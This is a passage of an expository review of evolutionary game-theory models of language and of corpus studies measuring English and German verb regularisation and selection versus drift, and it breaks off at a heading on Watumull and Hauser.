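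The model fits the direction of the difference better than its size. With μ at 0.23, it puts the groups at 36 and 64 per cent or further apart for any positive σ. A split of 42 to 58, which is close to Eckert's data, requires a μ of at least 0.244, or 0.28 if σ is 1. The estimate from listening experiments is probably too rough to distinguish 0.23 from 0.244. The symmetric model can't explain why burnouts were ahead, because the reverse is equally stable. Kauhanen therefore added adults as a third group, from which burnouts want to distance themselves more than jocks do, and made the switch to the new vowel more likely than the switch back. In numerical solutions of this version, burnouts are ahead.

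Teenagers can adjust to one another quickly, but the vowel change took generations. Kauhanen treats the change as slow enough that the students are always close to equilibrium, and the equilibrium moves as the rates of switching change.

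## 2000 to 2023: why populations can settle on imperfect languages

In the symmetric models of grammar, all grammars work equally well once everybody shares one. Vocabularies, by contrast, differ in quality. Selection favoured better communicators in the 1999 simulations, yet many of the error-free populations settled on a vocabulary in which two objects share a signal. Several mathematicians and economists have since worked out why this happens and whether a population can escape.

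### Which languages are evolutionarily stable

Peter Trapa and Nowak classified the stable languages in 2000. Pawlowitsch (2006), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*, restates their theorem for equal numbers of objects and signals. A language is evolutionarily stable if and only if speakers use a separate signal for each object and listeners match each signal to the object it stands for. The speaking matrix P then has a single 1 in every row and every column, and the listening matrix Q is P with its rows and columns exchanged.

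With n objects and n signals, there are n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) evolutionarily stable languages, which makes two for two objects and six for three. If the numbers of objects and signals differ, there are none.

The reason is that different languages can score equally well. Suppose a newcomer listens like a native, using Q, but speaks according to another matrix P′ that works just as well with native listeners as P does. The newcomer then scores as much with natives as natives score with one another. Two such newcomers also score the same with each other, since each speaks by P′ and listens by Q. Selection therefore does not remove them. The same holds for an alternative way of listening, so in a stable language P must be the only best reply to Q, and Q the only best reply to P.

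In every language that isn't one-to-one, speakers or listeners can choose between equally good options. If two objects share a signal, the listener can guess either one. If an object has two signals that listeners understand, the speaker can use either. If nobody makes a certain signal, listeners can interpret it however they like.

Trapa and Nowak also showed that a combination of selection and drift can lead from any random language to a perfect or nearly perfect one, according to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography. This does not imply that a population is likely to get there soon.

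The theorem seemed to conflict with the simulations. In 1999 Nowak and David Krakauer had conjectured that languages with homonyms could be evolutionarily stable, but the theorem rules this out. Pawlowitsch, an economist, resolved the conflict by using neutral stability, which requires only that no rare alternative can do better than the language.

### A language with no way up

In a hypothetical group, speakers have three signals (a bark, a cough and a whistle) for three objects (leopards, eagles and snakes). They bark for half of the leopards they see, cough for the other half, and whistle for both eagles and snakes.

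| Speaking matrix P | Bark | Cough | Whistle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leopard | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Eagle | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Snake | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Listeners take both a bark and a cough to mean a leopard. When they hear a whistle, they guess.

| Listening matrix Q | Leopard | Eagle | Snake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bark | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cough | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whistle | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Listeners always identify leopards and are right about eagles and snakes half the time, so the payoff is 2 out of 3. Everyone would do better if the cough were reserved for snakes. But if one individual starts coughing at snakes, the others think of leopards, and a listener who starts taking coughs to mean snakes misunderstands half of the leopard calls. Someone who makes both changes scores 1.5 with the others, who score 2 with one another.

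To match the natives' score with natives, a newcomer has to whistle for eagles and snakes, because natives never take any other call to mean either one. It also has to take barks and coughs to mean leopards. It may bark more often than the natives do, or guess "snake" more often, but two such newcomers still score 2 with each other. No rare alternative can therefore beat the language, so it is neutrally stable.

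Pawlowitsch found a general test that uses only the columns of the two matrices. Take any pair P and Q that is a Nash equilibrium, so that neither speaking nor listening could improve on its own. The pair is neutrally stable exactly when two conditions hold:

- P and Q do not both have a column of zeros. A column of zeros in P is a signal nobody makes, and one in Q is an object nobody ever infers.
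- In neither matrix does a column have a largest entry that occurs more than once and lies strictly between 0 and 1.

The group with three animals passes the test. In P, the bark and cough columns each have a single largest entry, ½. The largest entry in the whistle column occurs twice, which is allowed because it is 1. In Q, the "leopard" column has two 1s, and the "eagle" and "snake" columns each have a single ½. Neither matrix has a column of zeros.

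Suppose instead that speakers use barks and coughs at random for leopards and eagles, that listeners guess at random when they hear either, and that everyone whistles only for snakes. The payoff is again 2, but this language fails the second condition. A newcomer who barks only for leopards and coughs only for eagles, and listens accordingly, scores 2 with the natives, because they treat barks and coughs alike. Two newcomers score 3 with each other, so their language spreads. Two languages can therefore have the same payoff, although only one keeps a population from moving to a better language. A neutrally stable language can contain homonyms and synonyms, but two objects cannot share the same two signals.

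The entries of P and Q can also be population averages, so a ½ may mean that everybody barks half the time or that half of the people always bark. In the second case, neutral stability allows some people to speak inconsistently with how they listen. If listeners never think of eagles, it doesn't matter what anyone says on seeing one, so some people may cough for eagles although they would take a cough to mean a leopard. Pawlowitsch proved that a neutrally stable population can include people who are partly inconsistent in this way, but nobody whose speaking and listening matrices are both one-to-one and match on no object. Selection on communication alone therefore doesn't fully guarantee the consistency between speaking and listening that is built into Hurford's Saussurean learners.

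### How drift opens a way out

Neutral stability leaves room for drift, which can weaken the trap. Let x be the share of leopard calls that are coughs, and y the share of whistles that listeners take to mean snakes. Newcomers who reserve the cough for snakes and the whistle for eagles score 2 − (x + y)/2 with the natives. They score 3 with each other, so they do better than the natives once their share of the population exceeds

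(x + y) / (2(1 + x + y)).

When x and y are both a half, the newcomers must make up a quarter of the population to spread. If drift has brought both down to a tenth, they need one person in twelve. If both reach zero, no native coughs or takes any signal to mean a snake, so newcomers do as well with natives as natives do with each other. A single pair of newcomers is then enough to start the spread. In Pawlowitsch's terms, both matrices now have a column of zeros.

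Drift can equally well raise x and y, and payoffs favor neither direction. *Neutral stability, drift, and the diversification of languages*, which Pawlowitsch wrote with Panayotis Mertikopoulos and Nikolaus Ritt, makes the same distinction for ambiguous languages. A mutant that gives every concept its own signal cannot invade them, but drift can displace them.

These results assume that all objects matter equally and all signals take the same effort. Suppose people whistle for both eagles and snakes, but use either a cough or a bark for leopards. If eagles matter more than snakes, listeners will always take a whistle to mean an eagle. That makes the language worse for snakes, and the population stays stuck as long as some people still cough at leopards. If coughing also takes more effort than barking, speakers will stop coughing at leopards, and selection can then make the cough the signal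 for snakes without waiting for drift. Real words surely differ in both importance and effort, so exact ties are probably rarer in actual vocabularies than in the model.

### Starting points that lead to imperfect languages

Whether a population gets stuck depends on the path it takes under the replicator equation. Because both partners always receive the same payoff, the population's average payoff rises along every path, and every path ends at a point of rest. The average can stop rising well short of the maximum, just as a climber who only walks uphill may end up on a lower summit or a flat ridge.

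Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, showed that with two equally common objects and two signals, almost every starting mixture ends in a perfect language. A starting mixture is the share of the population that uses each combination of speaking and listening rules. With three objects and three signals, there are already 729 combinations, from 27 speaking rules and 27 listening rules. With three or more objects and as many signals, some share of starting mixtures never reaches a perfect language. Huttegger's theorem shows that this share is above zero but does not give its size.

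Huttegger also proved that when one of two objects is more common than the other, a positive share of starting points leads to populations in which listeners always assume the more common one. In simulations where one object was far more common, nearly as many starting points led to this outcome as to a perfect language. The loss is small in that case, because a listener who ignores the calls is nearly always right.

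Hofbauer and Huttegger (2015), in *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games*, listed every Nash equilibrium of the signaling game with three objects and three signals. Only four payoffs are possible at these equilibria.

| Payoff out of 3 | Languages | Stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Six one-to-one languages | Evolutionarily stable |
| 2 | 72 families of languages with some ambiguity | 45 of the families contain neutrally stable languages |
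| 1.5 | Six languages in which each object has two signals and each signal two objects | Not stable |
| 1 | One family in which signals tell listeners nothing | Not stable |

The 72 families at payoff 2 are connected, so a population could in principle drift from one to the next without its payoff changing. Some members of these families are unstable, and a population that drifts to one of them can then evolve a perfect language.

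Hofbauer and Huttegger then added mutation to the replicator equation, which weakly but steadily pushes the population towards an even mixture of all strategies. With three signals, every rest point close to an imperfect language becomes unstable, and only those close to the six perfect languages remain stable. In an earlier study of two signals, they had found that the mutation rates can determine whether a state of partial communication is stable, so mutation does not prevent imperfect communication in every game.

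A population can be slow to leave an unstable point. Selection does not act along the neutrally stable families, so the push away from them can be only about as strong as mutation. If mutation is rare, a population may stay near an imperfect language for a very long time. Stability analysis shows the direction of change, but estimating how long the change takes also requires the rates.

### Finite populations in the long run

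The replicator equation leaves out chance. Fox, Touri and Shamma (2013), in *Dynamics in atomic signaling games*, studied a finite number of players, each of whom always uses one signal per object and one interpretation per signal. In each round, every player reconsiders its language with some probability. A player that does usually copies the player with the highest payoff, but with a small probability ε it switches to a random language, which may be required to be similar to its old one.

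Without these random switches, copying ends with everybody using the same language, efficient or not. The switches keep the population from ever settling permanently. Fox and colleagues proved that, as ε approaches zero, the population spends almost all its time in states where everybody uses the same maximally efficient language.

The proof compares the number of mutations needed to move to a better language with the number needed to move to a worse one. In a shared but imperfect language, at least one object cannot be communicated and at least one signal conveys nothing. A player who links the two loses nothing with the others, so its payoff is at least as high as anyone else's. The others may then copy that player, so a single mutation can move the whole population to a better language. Moving to a worse language takes at least two mutations, because a lone player with the worse language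 has a lower payoff than everybody else and nobody copies it. If ε is 0.001, a step that needs two mutations is very roughly a thousand times rarer than one that needs a single mutation.

The infinite population could get stuck because a mixture of barks and coughs for leopards could last forever. In a finite group, copying removes such mixtures, and one signal goes unused. Chance thus produces the change that required drift in the example of the three animals. Fox and colleagues proved the same theorem for players who copy the best player in a random sample instead of the best player in the whole group.

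A population does not keep its efficient language forever. In a simulation with ten players, three objects and a high mutation rate of 0.2, nearly everyone used the same perfect language for a time before the group shifted to another of the six. Fox and colleagues compare this to natural languages, which keep changing although their speakers still understand one another.

The theorem concerns the limit of rare mutation and unlimited time. Rarer mutations make efficient languages dominate more completely in the long run, but they also make that run longer. One of their simulations, which reached efficient languages within 300 rounds, had 20 players (30 according to the text), a revision probability of 0.3 and an ε of 0.01. With 20 players, that gives about one mutation every 17 rounds. If ε were one in a million, a mutation would occur only about once every 170,000 rounds, and most mutations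 don't help. If a round is a human generation of 25 years, that is about four million years, which is longer than our species has existed. If a round is a month in which people pick up one another's words, it is about 14,000 years.

Fox and colleagues don't estimate how long a population needs to leave an imperfect vocabulary, so their result is compatible with Pawlowitsch's. A population can keep such a vocabulary for as long as anyone would observe it, even if, over an infinite future, it spends a negligible share of the time with it. Similarly, learning errors in the 1999 simulations freed populations from poor vocabularies only when the errors were fairly common.

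### Who talks to whom

In all these models, anyone can meet anyone else. *On the evolutionary language game in structured and adaptive populations* (Danovski and Brede, 2022) instead placed 400 to 500 simulated individuals on networks, where each communicated only with its neighbours about five objects, using five signals. At each step, one parent was chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, and its child replaced one of the parent's neighbours. As in the 1999 model, the child learned by sampling, here from the parent, the parent's neighbours or both.

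The shape of the network affected how fast a common language emerged but not how good it was. Populations on a ring, where a new word can spread only between neighbours, took much longer than those on networks with a few long-distance links. In one set of 30 runs with 400 individuals, every run reached a common language within two million births, enough to replace the whole population 5,000 times. Even a well-connected group can therefore need many generations in this model.

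The more children learned from neighbours instead of the parent, the more slowly the population converged. But the best languages appeared when neighbours had a weight of 10 to 20 per cent, on networks with random or very unequal numbers of links. Danovski and Brede suspect that a little outside influence supplies variety for selection to act on, while more of it dilutes the good languages that successful parents pass on. If so, a little learning from neighbours has roughly the same effect as moderate learning errors.

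When children on a square grid with an even number of rows learned only from their parent's neighbours, the population could settle into a checkerboard of two languages instead of reaching a common one. A parent on a black square has neighbours only on white squares. Its child moves to a white square and learns from people on white squares, so the pattern persists even though neighbours cannot understand each other. Adding a single link between any two individuals was enough to break the pattern. Danovski and Brede regard the checkerboard as a product of their model's rules, with no counterpart in real societies.

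They also let individuals change their connections. When people preferred to link to good communicators, the network split into a dense core with a common language and a fringe of isolated individuals, who made up almost a quarter of the population. Those in the core understood one another as well as people on a fixed network did. The average payoff still fell, because the isolated individuals communicated with nobody.

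### When speakers and listeners want different things

The imperfect languages described so far all arose among partners who both want to be understood. But partners' interests can conflict, as when a hungry chick begs from a parent who has other chicks to feed, or a job applicant wants to seem better qualified than they are. In *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language*, Krieger (2023) studied how a vocabulary evolves under such conflicts, starting from a 1982 result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel.

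Crawford and Sobel asked how much a speaker can convey in a single exchange when the listener knows that the speaker would like a somewhat larger response. For example, suppose a chick's hunger is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The parent would like to give an amount of food equal to the hunger, and the chick would like b more. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the amount given and the amount it prefers. If the parent believed exact reports, every chick would exaggerate by b, so exact reports cannot be an equilibrium.

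Vague words can. Let each word cover a range of hunger, and let the parent respond to a word with the middle of its range. A chick on the border between two words must be indifferent between them, which means that its preferred amount lies halfway between the two responses. From this it follows that each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it. For N words to fit between 0 and 1, b must satisfy

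2N(N − 1)b < 1.

Two words are possible if b is below 1/4, three if it is below 1/12 and four if it is below 1/24. When b is 0.1, one word covers hunger up to 0.3, and the parent responds with 0.15. The other covers hunger above 0.3, and the parent responds with 0.65. A chick with a hunger of 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both responses.

The size of the conflict, b, limits how many words a language can have but doesn't determine which language people will use. For any b, there are also equilibria with fewer words, down to one in which the chick's calls mean nothing. Crawford and Sobel thought that players would choose the most informative equilibrium because it stands out, but this argument, like Lewis's appeal to salience, is hard to apply to chicks.

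Krieger modelled how evolution selects the strategies of speakers and listeners when there are three levels of need (0, ½ and 1), three words and five possible responses (0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1). Krieger compared twelve games. In one, speakers and listeners want the same response at every level of need. In the other eleven, speakers at some levels want a larger response than listeners would like to give. Krieger measured conflict by adding up these differences in steps of a quarter, which gives a score from 0 to 6. A hundred speakers and a hundred listeners formed separate populations, and individuals with higher payoffs had more offspring. Each offspring learned from a hundred samples of its parent's behaviour for each level of need, if a speaker, or for each word, if a listener. Occasionally a mutant adopted a random strategy.

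After 1,000 generations most speakers still used three words if the conflict was below 2. They tended to use two words when it was between 2 and 4, and only one when it was higher. The total conflict does not fully determine the number of words, since two-word languages arose in only one of the three games with a conflict of exactly 2. In that game speakers with no need and speakers with moderate need both want half a portion, so both use the word for moderate need and the word for no need becomes useless. At the highest conflict everybody wants the full portion and uses the strongest word, so listeners cannot learn the speaker's need from it.

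The populations tended to use the most informative language that the conflict of interest allows, as Crawford and Sobel had expected. But every run began with a fully informative language, so the simulations show how much of a good vocabulary survives a conflict. They are weaker evidence that a population starting without a good vocabulary would reach the same level.

Words also lost their force. Speakers with little need borrowed the word for great need, listeners responded by giving less, and speakers moved on to another word. The greater the conflict, the more often the words' order of strength changed. Krieger then added a new word every 500 generations, and listeners at first took each new word in the most extreme sense. In one of the two-word games, speakers who used only two words still did best when mutation was rare. When mutation was common, speakers who used every available word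 did best, so old words stayed in use alongside new ones.

Krieger sees the same cycle in English intensifiers, words such as *very*, *so* and *really* that strengthen an adjective. The oldest on record, *swithe*, came from a word for "strong", grew common and then disappeared. Others come back after a period of neglect. In Toronto, younger speakers have revived some that older speakers hardly use. In a numerical example from British football coverage, reports of players giving 110 per cent effort were followed by reports of 120, 130 and 140 per cent, and the earlier figures remained in use.

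The comparison supports the general pattern better than it supports the link between conflict and vocabulary size. None of the eight studies of intensifiers that Krieger compared tracked more than five words, but researchers choose how many words to track, and the model's speakers began with only three. The rate at which words changed rank ran from 0 to 0.01 in the simulations and from 0.002 to 0.051 in the studies, so the ranges overlap only at the lower end. Among the studies, the rate was lowest in written texts and highest in teenagers' speech. Krieger suggests that the stakes are more immediate in conversation than in writing, but nobody measured how far speakers' and listeners' interests diverged in either.

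The exaggerated football figures can also change within a generation. In Krieger's model, speakers learn their vocabulary once, and words rise and fall as children replace parents. The football reports span only twenty years, and in a subset about one coach, Antonio Conte, new percentages appeared while the older ones remained in occasional use.

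## Since 2007: rates of language change measured in historical texts

Nowak and colleagues counted time in generations in their models, and nobody has measured the payoffs and group sizes needed to convert those generations into years. Historical texts, however, have dates, and in 2007 Nowak, by then at Harvard, and four colleagues used them to measure how fast one part of English has changed.

### Twelve centuries of irregular verbs

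English speakers form the past tense of most verbs by adding *-ed*. Fewer than 3 per cent of verbs are irregular, but these include the ten most common, among them *be*, *say* and *go*. The *-ed* ending descends from a pattern that three-quarters of Old English verbs followed. Many of the exceptions have since become regular. For example, the past tense of *help* was once *holp*.

Lieberman, Michel and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying the evolutionary dynamics of language*, listed every irregular verb they found in eleven reference works on Old and Middle English. They removed the verbs that have since disappeared from English, which left 177. Of these, 145 were still irregular in the Middle English of about 1200, and 98 are irregular today.

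They then sorted the verbs into six bins by frequency of use, each covering a tenfold range. No adequate collection of Old English texts exists, so they took the frequencies from 17.9 million words of modern text. They also looked up 50 verbs in Middle English texts, and only five had changed in frequency by more than a factor of ten.

| Share of all verb use | Examples | Irregular around 800 | Around 1200 | Today | Half-life from the counts (years) | Published half-life (years) |
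| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 1 in 10 | be, have | 2 | 2 | 2 | none lost | 38,800 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | say, go | 11 | 11 | 11 | none lost | 14,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | help, write | 37 | 37 | 33 | 7,300 | 5,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | sing, bake | 65 | 57 | 37 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | sting, glide | 50 | 29 | 14 | 650 | 700 |
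| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | slink, chide | 12 | 9 | 1 | 330 | 300 |

A half-life is the time in which half of the verbs in a bin become regular, if each verb's chance of doing so stays the same from year to year. In the fifth row, 14 of 50 verbs have stayed irregular for 1,200 years, which gives a half-life of 1,200 × ln 2 / ln(50/14), or about 650 years. Lieberman and colleagues report 700 years.

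No verb in the top two rows has regularised, so the half-lives of 14,400 and 38,800 years are extrapolated from the rarer verbs. The other published half-lives rise much more evenly from row to row than the counts do, so they probably also come from a fitted line rather than from each row's counts.

The main finding is that an irregular verb's half-life grows with the square root of its frequency, so a verb used 100 times less often regularises ten times as fast. The fitted exponent was 0.51 between Old and Modern English and 0.48 between Middle and Modern English; an exact square root would give 0.5. These exponents don't depend on the dates chosen for Old and Middle English, because changing a date changes the half-lives in all the frequency bins by the same factor.

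But the line is fitted to four points, and the points at either end depend on a few verbs. In the third row only *help*, *reach*, *walk* and *work* regularised. In the last row every verb except *slink* did, and if one more had stayed irregular, the half-life would be about 460 years instead of 330. Bins two rows apart differ about a hundredfold in frequency, so under the square-root rule their half-lives should differ tenfold. The counts give a factor of 11 between the third and fifth rows and 4.4 between the fourth and sixth. Rare verbs clearly regularise sooner, but the square root only roughly describes how much sooner.

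The list as a whole regularized at a nearly constant rate. The number of irregular verbs fell from 177 to 145 in the first 400 years, a half-life of about 1,390 years, and then to 98 in the next 800 years, a half-life of about 1,415 years. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that neither the Norman invasion nor the printing press had disrupted the process.

This study measures the pace of cultural change but includes no game or payoff for being understood, so it does not test the earlier models directly. A half-life of 700 years is compatible with almost any payoff, including none. Nowak's model of words as infections also made survival depend on frequent use, but in that model a rare word disappears from the language, whereas in this study the verb survives and loses only its irregular past tense. Lieberman and colleagues cite a simpler explanation from linguistics, that people learn rare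 irregular forms less readily and forget them sooner.

They also forecast that, if the trend continues, 83 of the 177 verbs will still be irregular in 2500. The next to regularise will probably be *wed*, which accounts for only about four in every million uses of verbs. Couples would then be "newly wedded" instead of "newly wed".

### Exceptions to the law

A half-life is useful for forecasting only if the rate of change stays constant, and in German it did not. Carroll, Svare and Salmons (2012) collected similar data for German, a close relative of English, in *Quantifying the evolutionary dynamics of German verbs*. According to Covington's *Regularization of strong verbs in modern German* (2019), they found around 190 strong verbs, which change their vowel in the past tense. Few of these verbs regularised before the early modern period, and then the number that did rose sharply.

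Frequency mattered in German too, but so did a verb's class, the group of verbs that change in the same way. Carroll, Svare and Salmons suggest that the later rise reflects changes in how people acquired and used German. They doubt that verbs have a general half-life. The English data can't settle this because they cover only three dates, too few to show whether the pace changed within the 800 years after 1200.

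The English list includes only verbs that were irregular in Old English, so it records irregular verbs becoming regular but misses regular verbs that became irregular. The number of verbs on the list that are still irregular would fall even if equal numbers of verbs changed in each direction. The list also counts a verb as unchanged if one irregular form replaces another. Pröbsting, in an essay on the causes of such changes, gives the example of *speak*, whose past tense went from *spake* to *spoke*.

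Cuskley, Pugliese and colleagues (2014), in *Internal and External Dynamics in Language*, counted both verbs that became regular and verbs that became irregular. They used texts dated 1830 to 1989 from the Corpus of Historical American English, and sampled the same number of verb uses from each decade so that later decades would not seem to have a wider range of verbs merely because more text survives from them. New verbs kept entering the language, nearly all of them regular, while the number of irregular verbs stayed about the same. Throughout the period, 65 to 70 per cent of past-tense uses were irregular.

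Among the 3,596 verb roots that occur in every decade, only 81 ever had two competing past tenses or switched from one to the other. Three switched completely to the regular form (*smelled*, *spilled* and *spelled*) and three to the irregular form (*quit*, *lit* and *wed*). *Wed* changed in the opposite direction from the 2007 forecast.

None of these six verbs is among the 177 from Old English, so the two studies mostly describe different verbs. Their rates of regularisation are also compatible. The published half-lives imply that about five of the 98 remaining verbs would regularise in 160 years, too few to stand out when other verbs were becoming irregular. Cuskley and colleagues change the interpretation. The rule that adds *-ed* has been spreading in American English because new verbs follow it, and hardly at all because old verbs convert to it.

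Cuskley and colleagues explain the shift towards irregular forms by similarity in sound. They sorted the irregular verbs into 52 classes according to how the past tense differs from the infinitive, so *ring* and *sing* belong together. Large, frequent classes seem to keep their rarer members irregular and attract new ones. *Light*, for example, joined the class of *hide*. The link between frequency and irregularity became clearer when they counted the frequency of a whole class instead of a single verb. *Semantics drives analogical change in Germanic strong verb paradigms* (2025) connects the vowel patterns of 107 strong verbs in 14 Germanic languages and dialects with another influence, the changing meaning of the present perfect.

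### Selection or drift

A form can become more common because people prefer it or by chance, as barks and coughs did in the 1999 model without selection. In *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017) asked whether selection or chance explains some well-known changes in English. "Selection" here covers any bias towards copying one form over another, whether because of its sound, its prestige or how easy it is to remember. Their co-author Joshua Plotkin had worked with Nowak on the original language game.

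They started from the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of drift in genetics. In each generation, speakers produce N instances of a verb's past tense, and each instance copies a random one from the generation before. If two forms are equally common, chance typically moves their shares by about five percentage points in a generation when N is 100, and by half a point when N is 10,000. N is a measure of how steadily a community passes a form on, not a count of people, and it depends partly on how often people hear the form.

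To detect selection, Newberry and colleagues used the frequency increment test, which geneticists had developed for DNA samples from different dates. They divided the period into bins and calculated each form's share in each bin. When a share moves from v to v′ over a time t, the test rescales the change to

Y = (v′ − v) / √(2v(1 − v)t),

because chance moves a share further when more time passes and when the two forms are about equally common. Under drift alone, rises and falls cancel out on average, so the values of Y should average about zero. A t-test then gives a p-value, the probability of an average at least this far from zero if only drift is at work.

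Suppose that the regular form's share in five successive bins is 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 per cent. The steps are so even that the p-value is about 0.0003, and drift is a very unlikely explanation. If the shares are instead 20, 50, 30, 70 and 60 per cent, the start and end are the same, but the p-value is about 0.5. With jumps of this size, chance could easily have produced the rise.

Newberry and colleagues applied the test to 704,081 instances of 36 verbs with two competing past tenses in American texts from 1810 to 2009. Six verbs had p-values below 0.05. Selection favoured the irregular form in four of them (*lit*, *woke*, *snuck* and *dove*) and the regular form in two (*weaved* and *smelled*). Testing 36 verbs would produce about two p-values below 0.05 by chance, so perhaps two of the six are false positives.

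For the other 30 verbs, drift alone was enough to explain the changes. Selection may still have acted on them, because a weak preference can't be detected when chance fluctuations are large. Newberry and colleagues think, for instance, that speakers probably preferred *knit* to *knitted*, but too weakly to affect the outcome.

Rhyme may explain some of the preferences for irregular forms. *Dove* spread as the past tense of *dive* while people were using *drive* and *drove* much more often, after the invention of cars. *Quit* replaced *quitted* while *split* was becoming more common, partly because *split* had acquired the meaning "leave". In all eleven cases where similar-sounding irregular verbs were becoming more common, the estimated selection favoured the irregular form.

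Drift could also explain why rare forms change faster. Among the 20 verbs that looked most like pure drift, rarer verbs had a lower N, so their forms fluctuated more by chance. Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2021), in *Drift as a driver of language change*, tested the idea by having people learn a miniature language with two nouns, one more frequent than the other, and two plural markers. The rarer noun became regular more quickly, and the results suggest that drift alone was enough to cause this. This explanation of the pattern that Lieberman and colleagues found would not require selective forgetting of rare verbs.

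Newberry and colleagues also studied two changes in sentence structure. In one, speakers of early modern English began to add *do* to negative sentences and questions, so *I know not* became *I do not know*, and *Know you?* became *Do you know?* In 20,729 sentences where *do* could have appeared, the test detected selection for it in negative statements (p = 0.005) and negative commands (p = 0.003), but not in affirmative questions (p = 0.18) or negative questions (p = 0.27), although *do* had become common in questions first. Newberry and colleagues suggest that *do* spread through questions by chance, and that people then preferred it elsewhere for consistency. The second suggestion has better support than the first, because a p-value of 0.18 fails to rule out drift but does not show that drift occurred.

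The other change was in how English speakers said "not". Between the 12th and 16th centuries, *Ic ne secge* became *I ne seye not* and then *I say not*. The test favoured selection at both steps (p = 0.02 and 0.04). One explanation is that speakers overuse an emphatic form until it loses its emphasis, as happened to the exaggerated words in Krieger's simulations.

### Dividing two centuries into bins

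A verb may occur a few times one year and not at all the next, so researchers have to group years before they can calculate shares. Newberry and colleagues grouped the years into 6 to 13 bins for each verb, with roughly equal numbers of instances in each bin. For *light*, the first bin covers 53 years and the last covers 15.

Karjus, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the analysis with thirteen ways of binning the data. The general result held up, since three to seven of the 36 verbs showed selection under most of the binning methods. But which verbs showed selection varied with the method. Only *light*, *smell*, *sneak* and *wake* did so under most methods, and *sneak* never did when all bins had the same number of years.

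The choice of bins can hide a change, as it does for the verb *burn*. In the original analysis, the share of *burned* is already 86 per cent in the first bin and changes little afterwards. With ten-year bins, it rises from 36 to 62 to 82 per cent over the first three, which looks like strong selection.

Karjus and colleagues also ran the test on artificial series in which they knew whether selection was present. With pure drift over 200 generations, the test wrongly detected selection in 5 per cent of the series, and in 11 per cent after they grouped the generations into 20 or 10 bins. At the higher rate, 36 drifting verbs would produce about four false alarms, nearly as many as the number of verbs that actually showed selection. The test could also miss very strong selection, because the change may be over within one or two bins. With 10 bins, it missed more than 90 per cent of such cases.

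Texts raise problems that don't arise with DNA samples. Many late instances of *spilt* are adjectives in the phrase *cry over spilt milk*, so they don't compete with *spilled*. Novelists revived *telled* to make characters sound a certain way. A preference can also reverse, as it may have for *knit*, and the test will then classify the rise and fall as chance. Karjus and colleagues recommend using the test to find general tendencies across many changes, and caution against relying on it for a single word.

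### Newer tests

Karsdorp, Manjavacas and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks*, trained a neural network on artificial series, half generated by drift alone and half with selection. They binned the series in many different ways during training so that the network learned to handle the differences. It gave the same answer for 24 of the 36 verbs however they binned the data. It found more selection than the 2017 test did, mostly in verbs with a sudden, steep change, but still classified a large group of verbs as drifting.

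In *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023) kept the Wright–Fisher model but calculated its probabilities more accurately, especially when one form is rare or selection is strong. Ten verbs showed selection with every bin size they tried. Four were becoming irregular (*catch*, *light*, *wake* and *quit*), and six regular (*learn*, *lean*, *burn*, *smell*, *dwell* and *spill*). For most of the others, drift was hard to rule out.

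The three methods agree on some verbs and disagree on others:

| Verb | Newberry and colleagues (p-value for drift) | Karsdorp and colleagues | Guerrero Montero and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| light | 0.003 | selection | selection for *lit* |
| smell | 0.05 | selection | selection for *smelled* |
| burn | 0.24 | selection | selection for *burned* |
| lean | 0.85 | selection | selection for *leaned* |
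| catch | 0.78 | drift | selection for *caught* |
| know | 0.34 | drift | drift not ruled out |

Both newer methods detect selection for *burned* and *leaned*, so the 2017 test probably missed some real preferences. The choice of bins still affected the results of Guerrero Montero and colleagues. They attribute this to the data, because speakers may use some forms less predictably than others.

They also tested one specific cause, speakers' reluctance to repeat a similar consonant by adding *-ed* to a verb that ends in *t* or *d*, as in *betted*. They compared 19 such verbs with 34 others in the Google Books collection and found that this reluctance tended to outweigh the preference for the regular ending. *Wed* is one of the 19, which may be why it did not behave as expected from its low frequency. *English verb regularization in books and tweets* calls the Google Books data ["highly problematic"].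 Guerrero Montero and colleagues acknowledge that scientific writing is over-represented in it, but see no reason why this would favour verbs with particular sounds.

Spanish spelling reforms of the 18th and 19th centuries provided a better check, because historians know when they happened. The method located them with good accuracy without using the known dates, so it can detect a shift in preference where one certainly occurred.

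Grammar may be less subject to chance than the past tenses of 36 verbs suggest. English speakers once said *she is come* where they now say *she has come*. *Detecting directional forces in the evolution of grammar* (2021) applied the neural network to this change in three large text collections. In the larger of two samples, it attributed the change to selection in 33 of 36 verbs. So the share of changes due to drift probably varies a good deal between parts of a language. Researchers are still working on the question. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026) treats tests based on the Wright–Fisher model as the main statistical alternative to models in which new words spread like epidemics.

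### Whether children drive the change

Text collections record which forms people used, but not who changed their habits. Most of Nowak and colleagues' models assume that each person learns a language only once, as a child. *How individuals change language* (2021) compared this assumption with others and found that it fits historical changes very poorly, whatever the model's other parameter values.

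Historical rates of change are hard to explain in communities as large as real ones. If people have only a weak preference for a new form, the time it needs to spread grows with the population, and in a large one it far exceeds the century or so that historical changes take. Random copying in the 1999 model slows down with population size in the same way. If the preference is strong, the form spreads quickly enough, but the rate at which successful new forms appear then depends much more heavily on population size than it does in the historical record.

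This result is more directly relevant to the earlier models than the half-lives of verbs are, because it concerns one of their assumptions. It is evidence against the versions in which children learn once from their elders, but it does not affect those in which each step of the equation is a round of talking and copying among people of any age.

### Watumull and Hauser's objection

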